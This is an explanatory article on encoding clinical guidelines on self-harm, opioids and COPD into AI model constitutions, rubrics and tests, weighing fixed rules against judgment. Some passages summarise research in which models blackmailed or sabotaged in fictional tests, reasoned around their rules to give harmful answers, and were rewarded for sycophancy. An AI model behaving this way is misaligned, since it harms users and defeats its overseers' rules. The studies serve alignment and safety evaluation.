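A model can interpret a standard with almost no extra effort, but users get bad answers when it interprets the standard wrongly, and clinicians have to read conversations to find out whether it did. Training also blurs the difference between a standard and a fixed rule. When a judge model uses a standard to label thousands of answers, its labels determine much of what the standard means before anyone uses the trained model. The trained model may then behave as if it were following an unwritten rule.

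Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. "Never discuss opioid doses" is a crude rule that would stop a model from helping a woman who asks whether her dose is too high. A developer can often fix a rule that covers too many cases by adding conditions, without leaving more to the model's judgment. But each condition takes time to write and gives the model one more thing to get wrong.

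### Why Anthropic prefers judgment

Anthropic has moved away from short principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Claude's 2023 constitution as a set of rigid, precise rules from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. This slightly overstates how rigid and precise they were, because some of the principles, such as the one about a desire solely for humanity's benefit, left plenty to interpretation. The 2026 constitution, which *Living constitutions* treats as the current one, is long and mostly explains values and reasons.

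*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. It says rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Otherwise it generally favours judgment, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps.

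Anthropic gives two reasons in Claude's constitution for generally favouring judgment over fixed rules. The first is that Claude is capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional, whom an employer trusts to work without a checklist. The second is that a model may learn more from a rule than the behaviour it prescribes. Anthropic's example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If training made Claude obey it even when a referral would do someone no good, Anthropic worries that Claude might come to see itself as more concerned with protecting itself than with helping people. That attitude could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

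Claude's constitution contains seven hard constraints, which no company or user can switch off. They cover extreme harms such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and none is about mental health. Claude can always comply with all seven by refusing. Many clinical rules, however, require action, and a model would break them by refusing to talk to someone who has taken an overdose.

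Other parts of the document come closer to clinical practice:

| Behaviour | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk | Companies that build products on Claude cannot switch it off |
| Follow safe messaging guidelines on suicide and self-harm, which advise on how to discuss these subjects safely | Companies can switch it off, for example for medical providers |
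| Suggest professional help when someone discusses personal struggles | Users can switch it off if there are no signs of risk |

Someone who wants to complain about a break-up can therefore ask Claude to stop suggesting therapy. Someone who has recently hurt themselves probably can't ask it to stop offering crisis line numbers, because a recent injury is a sign of risk. But Claude has to decide what counts as a sign of risk, so even this fairly firm rule depends on judgment.

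The constitution mentions the safe messaging guidelines without copying them or identifying who wrote them. This avoids errors in rewriting the guidelines, but a clinician can't check which version Claude has learned.

### Does it help to train with reasons?

Askell and Carlsmith describe their worry about the professional-help rule as Anthropic's current understanding, and cite no experiment with that rule. The worry depends on the claims that training on a narrow subject changes a model's wider character and that an unexplained rule can change it for the worse.

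There is good evidence for the first claim. Earlier researchers had found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a narrow set of good examples can make a model behave well in general. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and wrote four constitutions based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics and the idea that AI should serve humans. Another model used each constitution to revise answers to harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the first model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 revised ones. In the narrow versions, the revised answers were all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

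The narrowly trained copies became safer on a general test and on subjects that the researchers had removed from the training data. They also tended to adopt the ethical outlook behind the answers they were trained on. For example, the copy trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. If 500 answers about harassment can have these effects, a rule about emotional conversations could plausibly affect a model's character. But these effects were beneficial, and none of the training concerned needless referrals.

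The second claim has weaker support. Anthropic researchers tested Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

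To produce the reasoning in the second set, the researchers had instructed the model to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so that set may have shown better values as well as more explanation. Neither set contained bare rules.

Kutasov and colleagues got an equally large improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. As a last step in making these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. These conversations are closer to counselling than the blackmail tests are, but a dilemma about copyright is still very different from a conversation about self-harm.

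Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared reasons and bare rules more directly. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including being honest and avoiding harm. One gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a duty to support America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The three trained models differed little in tests of honesty and misaligned behaviour.

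The researchers also trained the models further, rewarding them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through, the models with constitutions answered 60 per cent of these requests harmfully, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same training. By the end, they gave harmful answers almost as often as the original model did. Neither rules nor reasons protected the models for long against training that rewarded harmful answers.

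The result counts against the idea that any reason is better than none. It is weaker evidence about good reasons, because American influence is an odd motive for not hurting people. NICE gives a reason directly connected to its rule to avoid risk labels, which is that a label such as "low risk" can lead staff to miss new dangers. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

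Reasons may be worth including even if they only benefit human readers. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), survey participants strongly preferred a constitution based on people's stated reasons and values to one produced by another method. Models trained on the two constitutions scored similarly on benchmarks.

Researchers could test Anthropic's example directly without much difficulty. They could train one copy of a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, and another to do so only when it would help the person. They could ask both copies about unrelated subjects, such as a tax form or a mistake in the model's own earlier answer. If the first copy hedged more or was slower to admit its mistake, that would support the worry about self-protection.

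### The case for fixed rules

An outsider can check a fixed rule much more easily than a principle that leaves room for judgment. If a company promises that its model will give emergency advice whenever a user reports an overdose, an auditor can collect a few hundred such conversations and count the failures. If the company promises that the model will "respond with good judgment", the auditor needs clinicians to assess every answer, and the clinicians may disagree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) similarly argues that when models describe their own rules, jurors may disagree about a vague rule such as "I aim to be a good and respectful model", but should agree more often about a precise one.

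Precise wording does not remove all disagreement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites research in which people and models still had considerable discretion when they used a detailed specification to label answers.

Rules may also suit small models, since Kundu and colleagues' general constitution worked against worrying traits only in their largest model. A company that runs a small model on a phone can't assume that it has the judgment Anthropic expects of Claude. Rules also help in an emergency, because the model can act without weighing anything first.

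A model with room for judgment may also argue itself out of an inconvenient principle. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, models were trained with rewards for harmful answers. Among the constitution-trained models, 92 per cent of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. One constitution-trained model argued that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The rule forbade helping anyone cause "serious harm", and "serious" left room for this argument, as it would in a principle about "serious mental health concerns". Tighter wording might not have helped, however, because the models could have found another excuse to give the answers that were rewarded.

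Some critics doubt that a model exercises judgment at all. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which itself compares models to judges, notes that people have called models "autocomplete on steroids" because they work by predicting the next piece of text. On this view, a model told to use its judgment has nothing like a clinician's experience to draw on. It produces whatever its training makes likely, which may well be a crisis line's phone number when a user mentions self-harm.

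But the doubt about whether a model really has judgment also applies to most rules, because the model has to recognise when a rule applies, such as when someone has hurt themselves. Only a rule that an ordinary program could apply, such as a search for certain words, would avoid this problem, and a word search would miss the man who gave away his dog. A developer can measure how often the model's decisions are wrong and compare the harm from those mistakes with the harm a rule would cause, without settling whether the model really has judgment.

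### A cost comparison

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. The comparison below applies this to referrals to a crisis service or other professional help. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the person is at serious risk. A model using its judgment fails to refer a share *m* of these people, and needlessly refers a share *f* of everyone else. A missed referral costs *C* and a needless one costs *c*. The average cost per conversation is then:

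- Judgment: *p·m·C* + (1 − *p*)·*f·c*
- Always refer: (1 − *p*)·*c*

"Always refer" is cheaper when *p·m·C* is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)·*c*.

Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of people at serious risk and needlessly refers 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 conversations on a general chatbot where *p* is 0.01, 100 people are at serious risk and the model misses 10 of them. "Always refer" catches those 10 but adds 9,405 needless referrals, so the rule is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 940 times as bad as a needless referral. If *p* is 0.2, perhaps because the rule applies only after someone mentions self-harm, that threshold falls to 38 times.

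The table shows how many times as bad a miss has to be for models with better and worse judgment, with *f* still at 0.05.

| Share of people at risk whom the model misses | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 235 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 940 | 38 |
| 2% | 4,700 | 190 |

A fixed rule therefore makes the most sense when the model is weak and the trigger is narrow. Many people would say that missing someone in danger is thousands of times as bad as showing someone else an unnecessary referral sentence, and that weighting would justify an "always refer" rule in most of these cells.

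Before accepting that, a developer should consider a more cautious form of judgment. Suppose an instruction to "refer if in doubt" reduced the misses to 3 per cent but raised needless referrals to 30 per cent. With *p* at 0.01 and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral, the results for 10,000 conversations would be:

| Policy | Misses | Needless referrals | Total cost, in units of *c* |
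|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgment | 10 | 495 | 10,495 |
| Cautious judgment | 3 | 2,970 | 5,970 |
| Always refer | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

"Always refer" narrowly beats the original judgment, but cautious judgment beats both.

The formula also assumes that every referral works, but some people will stop talking as soon as they see a phone number. Suppose that giving the number automatically drives away 15 of every 100 people at serious risk, while giving it at the right time drives away 5 per cent of those who receive it. With the original 10 per cent miss rate, relying on judgment would miss 10 people and drive away 4.5 of the remaining 90, so 14.5 would go without help, compared with 15 under the automatic rule. The rule would then be the worse choice however harmful a miss is, because it would no longer reduce the number of people who go without help.

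The formula has other limitations. Someone who sees the same phone number in every conversation may stop noticing it, so needless referrals do more harm over time. The developer also has to estimate *m* from test conversations, and clinicians may disagree about who was at serious risk. Finally, the formula covers only referrals, but a person who is bleeding also needs first aid.

### Combining rules and judgment

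A developer doesn't have to choose one form for the whole constitution. It can set a firm minimum for emergencies and give the reason:

> If someone's life may be in danger now, use your first reply to tell them how to get urgent help. They may leave before you can send a second one.

For less urgent conversations, the developer can write a default and name its exceptions:

> When someone talks about self-harm and is not in immediate danger, respond to what they have said, then mention once where they can find support. Leave out the mention if they already know where to find support and don't want to hear it again, unless there are new signs of danger.

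An auditor can check the minimum by counting, at least in clear emergencies. The default lets the model choose the timing but does not let it ignore danger.

Worked cases can show how the two fit together. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares this approach to legal precedent, in which a past decision supplies a rule and its facts show how the rule applies. Clinicians could write cases like these:

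| Conversation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hurt themselves tonight, has treated the wound and is safe. They are ashamed and don't want another phone number. | Talk about the shame and leave out the number | The exception to the default applies |
| Someone has taken an overdose and asks the model not to tell them to call anyone. | Tell them to get urgent medical help | The minimum has no exception for requests |
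| A man has given away his dog and said goodbye to his friends, but hasn't mentioned suicide. | Ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and tell him how to get urgent help | The minimum depends on danger, not on particular words |

The clinicians should vary any details in the examples that don't affect the right answer. If everyone who gets urgent help in the examples has taken an overdose, the model may learn to associate urgent help with pills and fail to recognize that the man with the dog needs it too.

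## How can the rules be tested against their source and kept up to date?

After writing a rule from a guideline, a developer needs to test whether the rule is faithful to the guideline, whether the model follows the rule, and whether people are better off as a result. These need separate tests because a rule can pass one and fail another.

| Case | Faithful? | Followed? | Do people fare better? |
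|---|---|---|---|
| A model tells every user to stay below 90 MME of opioids a day | No | Yes | Probably not, since someone on a high dose may stop suddenly |
| A constitution repeats NICE's advice against risk labels, but the model calls a user "low risk" | Yes | No | Probably not, if the user cancels an appointment |
| An AI tool applies heart failure guidelines to an 87-year-old woman with swollen feet | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

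The woman was a real patient whose case Kaul and Khurshid (2026) discuss in *Position*. One of her medicines, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to reduce it worsened her low potassium. Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from guidelines and other medical literature. It recommended a higher dose of furosemide and called its plan "guideline-directed". Her own doctor had replaced the diltiazem and lowered the furosemide, which worked. One published success can't show how often this happens, but guidelines rarely cover drugs that treat the side effects of other drugs.

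### Comparing a rule with its source

The simplest check on faithfulness is a traceability table, which puts each principle beside the passage it came from. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to testing AI models' clinical reasoning in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Physicians wrote 6,411 scoring criteria and linked every medical claim to the exact words in a particular version of a source. An AI agent checked whether each criterion was verified, lacked evidence, or relied on a source that did not apply to the patient, and physicians then reviewed its findings.

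For principles about self-harm, the table might look like this:

| Principle | NICE's self-harm guideline, September 2022 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Do not call anyone low, medium or high risk | Do not sort people into these levels to predict suicide or repeated self-harm | Verified |
| Suggest distraction techniques to anyone who self-harms | Discuss these with people in ongoing care who cannot yet resist the urge, after talking to the wider team | Wrong population |
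| Always create a safety plan | "Consider" a safety plan | Strength changed |
| If someone thinks a low score means they can go without care, explain that a score cannot show that | No such recommendation, though the committee worried that "low risk" labels hide new dangers | Developer's inference |

The developer's inference may be perfectly sensible, but a clinician should know that NICE didn't write it.

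People who check their own rules tend to see what they meant to write. Back-translation, a method that translators use for questionnaires, reduces this problem. A clinician who has not seen the guideline reads only the rule and writes down the clinical recommendation it seems to express. Someone else then compares that recommendation with the guideline. From "Advise people with COPD against inhaled steroids", the clinician would probably write that nobody with COPD should take them. The comparison would reveal limits in the guideline that are missing from the rule. The clinician has to avoid filling gaps from memory, because restoring a missing exception would hide the error.

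Paired conversations test the rule in use. The two conversations in a pair are identical except for one fact that should change the answer.

| Situation | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has cut their arm | It is still bleeding, so the model asks about the wound and helps them get care | They have had it treated and are safe, so the model doesn't ask about it again |
| Someone with COPD and few symptoms asks about inhaled steroids | They have never used one, so the model explains why a doctor may advise against starting | They already use one, so the model tells them not to stop without asking their doctor |
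| Someone asks what a "low risk" score means | They are writing an essay, so the model explains the scale | They have hurt themselves and want to cancel an appointment, so the model explains that the score can't show they need no care |

The developer counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that asks everyone about bleeding would get half of the conversations about cuts right but none of the pairs. Other pairs should differ in a fact that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the person's name.

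If the model fails on a pair of conversations, the developer can ask a clinician to answer both using only the principle. If the clinician also answers incorrectly, the principle needs rewriting. Otherwise, the model is probably misapplying it.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

Some rules are unclear enough that careful readers reach different verdicts on the same answer. He and colleagues measure this disagreement with entropy:

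*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of readers who give verdict *y*, such as "complies" or "does not comply". If nine out of ten readers say an answer complies, the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the maximum for two verdicts, and full agreement gives 0.

To imitate a range of readers, He and colleagues gave one judge model 12 different instructions adapted from the ways in which courts interpret statutes. One instruction, for example, was to read the rule narrowly, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The researchers then had a second model reduce the disagreement by rewriting the rule:

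1. The second model receives the rule and three conversations that divided the readers.
2. It writes ten revisions.
3. The judge model applies each revision to a set of difficult conversations, and the revision with the lowest average entropy replaces the rule.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops early if the average falls by less than 0.01.

The researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting, with a reward for agreement and for small edits. They tested the results on 5,000 other conversations. The best revisions lowered the entropy of all five rules they tried, including these:

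| Original rule, in brief | Revision, in brief | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and independence | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |

The revised rule about torture requires less, because a response only has to avoid promoting torture. A soup recipe plainly does that, but readers could disagree about whether it "opposes" torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions found no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee that a rule keeps its writer's intent. In a clinical constitution, the same process could turn "Help the person stay safe" into "Do not encourage self-harm". Readers would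 agree more often about whether a response followed the rule, but the rule would no longer require the model to help. It is safer to use entropy to find unclear rules and have clinicians rewrite them while consulting the guideline.

A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and tell the judge model how to interpret it. When He and colleagues gave five judge models the same interpretive instruction, the models usually disagreed less, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule.

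### Looking for conflicts

Rules that are clear on their own can still conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, describes a way to find such conflicts. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests, each setting two values against each other, and collected answers from 12 models. The answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

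Three judge models then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models broke the specification in 0.7 per cent of cases where their answers were most alike, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where their answers differed most. If very different answers all break the rules, it may be impossible to satisfy the rules together. In one case, the specification required the models both to assume good intentions and to avoid giving risky information, and any answer would have broken one of the two requirements.

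The researchers also found gaps. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed all of them, though only some suggested safer alternatives. Judges using a clinical constitution with the same gap would pass a response that only refused to help someone in distress.

Agreement between the judges was only 0.42 (kappa). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of answers, while the other two flagged about 36 per cent, so some of the reported violations are disagreements about wording. The models are also old now. But the method would save clinicians a lot of reading, because a developer could generate conversations in which two clinical principles conflict and send clinicians only those where models' answers differ.

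### A rubric is a second translation

Developers usually turn principles into a rubric to measure whether a model follows them, and meaning can be lost again at this step. The principle "Find out how serious the injury is, unless they have already made this clear" might become the rubric item "Asks how serious the injury is". A model would then lose a point for not asking someone who had just described the wound.

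In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned all of Claude's 2026 constitution into a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text into sections and wrote an item for each behaviour it found, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and grading notes. After several rounds of revision, the rubric had 329 items. The researchers split any item that mixed opposite faults, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback, for example, have separate scores.

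The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

Reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is the answer's score on one item, and each *w* is that item's weight. To find starting weights, the researchers had a model use the constitution to rank answers, then calculated which weights best predicted the rankings. They did this separately for three open models.

For one of the three models, Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. A developer who trained Gemma on its own rankings would therefore have rewarded it for telling users what they wanted to hear. Because the item had a visible weight, Gaebler and colleagues could correct it. They tested the effect by asking each model to rate the same text for a user who said they liked it and for one who said they disliked it. With a strong penalty on sycophancy, the gap between the two ratings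 shrank substantially in all three models.

To detect sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the model's judgment has changed. The two conversations form a pair that differs only in the user's opinion, which should not affect the judgment.

The experiments used only 89 of the 329 items. The researchers kept the items they wanted to adjust, plus any whose scores varied at least as much as those of a behaviour that appears in a tenth of answers (an entropy of 0.47 bits). Like Kyrychenko and colleagues' method for shortening a constitution, this filter could remove a rarely needed item about overdoses, unless the developer added a set of conversations about overdoses. Gaebler and colleagues point out that developers can't directly control any behaviour missing from the rubric.

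### Do physicians' criteria record opinion or evidence?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical rubric and has 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, which are specific to each conversation. There are also 34 standard criteria for 3,671 of the conversations. Several physicians validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as referring emergencies. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower.

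Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object to HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion. They fear that this reliance turns regional biases and individual habits into standards, a problem especially for poorer countries, whose diseases and guidelines differ. They want developers to link each criterion to a specific version of a guideline, give more weight to criteria backed by better evidence, and allow exceptions for local circumstances.

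The links would make the criteria much easier to check, but weighting the criteria by evidence alone could be dangerous. NICE found no research evidence for its advice to teachers and prison staff about dealing with an injury, yet a model that ignores a bleeding wound has made a serious mistake. Each criterion's weight should also depend on how much harm would result from failing to meet it.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians applying HealthBench's criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases, slightly less often than OpenAI's clinicians did. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria explained 15.8 per cent. Most of the rest depended on the individual case. The odds of disagreement were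 about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test conversations should therefore include the facts a clinician would need, although this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

A later version, HealthBench Professional (2026), has 525 conversations that medical professionals started. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86 per cent of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. This weakens the objection that such criteria are mere opinion, at least for this version. Kaul and Khurshid worry instead that doctors may defer to documents rather than use their own experience when they write criteria, since doctors in large studies follow guidelines only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. But some of this gap between guidelines and practice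 must come from outdated knowledge and mistakes, which a rubric shouldn't copy.

Kaul and Khurshid also show that agreement with physicians is not the same as accuracy. GPT-4.1, the judge model in HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. For 5,105 verdicts on whether an answer was factually correct, they found that the data fit GPT-4.1 being right 66 per cent of the time and the physicians 88 per cent, but also fit GPT-4.1 being right every time and the physicians 78.5 per cent.

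The test that Zhao and colleagues built comes close to what Mutisya and colleagues asked for. It uses Chinese-language materials and has three levels:

| Level | Task | Range of scores for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | Choose the recommendation that a guideline makes | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standard cases | Answer a stated clinical question with the necessary facts supplied | 0.292–0.658 |
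| Real laboratory reports | Notice an unstated problem and apply the right evidence | 0.182–0.447 |

The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the levels differ in format and scoring as well as difficulty. On the laboratory reports, models also lost points if they did not name a source. Even so, a model that can recite a recommendation may not recognize when it applies. A developer who asks a model what NICE advises about self-harm learns very little about how it will respond to someone who has just cut themselves.

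Rubrics can also reward longer answers. Two models scored higher when Zhao and colleagues asked them for more detailed answers, but someone who is ashamed and frightened may be better off with three sentences. Points for minor virtues can make up for a serious omission, too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory in this way and uses a threshold instead.

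The format of a test can also affect its results. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes researchers who examined how often a health chatbot underestimated the urgency of a case. They concluded that the rate depended heavily on the test's format and might not reflect how the system behaves in use.

### Measuring what happens to people

Few studies use patient outcomes to judge whether a model's answers are right. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 789 published evaluations of language models that involved treatment, and 702 of them did not do this.

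A company could compare two versions of a rule by randomly assigning consenting users to them and recording who reached care. Suppose 10 per cent of users reach care under the old rule and 12 per cent under the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 3,800 people in each group. It would need far more to detect a change in rare harms. If one user in 1,000 comes to serious harm under the old rule and the new rule prevents a fifth of these cases, each group would need about 350,000 people. Only the largest companies could run that trial, so smaller ones would have to rely on the other tests and on investigating individual cases.

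### How quickly guidelines go out of date

A rule that passes every test can become wrong when the evidence changes. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* summarises a 2001 study of 17 American guidelines by Shekelle and colleagues. They estimated that no more than 90 per cent of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and that about half were out of date after 5.8 years. They advised reassessing guidelines every three years.

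*Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites later research on individual recommendations, which found that about 20 per cent were out of date within three years. At that rate, about 20 of the 102 recommendations in NICE's self-harm guideline would need changing after three years. They may go out of date more slowly, since many rest on the committee's experience rather than on trials that a newer trial could overturn.

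Committees often take longer than three years to update a guideline. *Updated recommendations* examined nine guidelines that NICE had updated by 2013 and found a median of 7.2 years between versions, so a developer who waits for a new edition may keep some outdated rules for years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NICE instead monitored its guidelines continuously and updated recommendations when something triggered a change, as McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. For most other subjects, the developer has to check for corrections, safety warnings and review decisions between editions.

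### Updating a prompt, a rubric and a trained model

When a recommendation changes, the traceability table shows which principles, rubric items and test conversations depend on it. The work needed to update the rule depends on where the rule is.

| Where the rule is | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Replaces the sentence and repeats the paired tests | The model may have learned the old advice in training and return to it |
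| Rubric | Rewrites the item and its grading notes, and checks that the judge model applies them correctly | The trained model doesn't change, and new scores aren't comparable with old ones until the developer regrades the stored answers |
| Trained model | Replaces the affected examples, trains the model again and repeats the tests, including some on unrelated subjects | Other training examples may still contain the old advice |

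Gaebler and colleagues had to fine-tune the model again to change even one weight in their reward. They could reuse the stored answers and select different ones. But if none of the stored answers followed a new recommendation, the developer would have to generate more. Some of their fine-tuned models also did slightly worse than the originals on tests of general ability, so the tests after an update should cover more than the rule that changed.

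Retraining takes time, so a developer can put the corrected rule in the system prompt first. If the old rule led the model to give dangerous advice about overdoses, the developer should make that change the same day. A change in which of two therapies to mention first can probably wait until the next round of training. If other companies run their own copies of the model, the developer also has to tell them about the correction, because changing its own prompt won't affect theirs.
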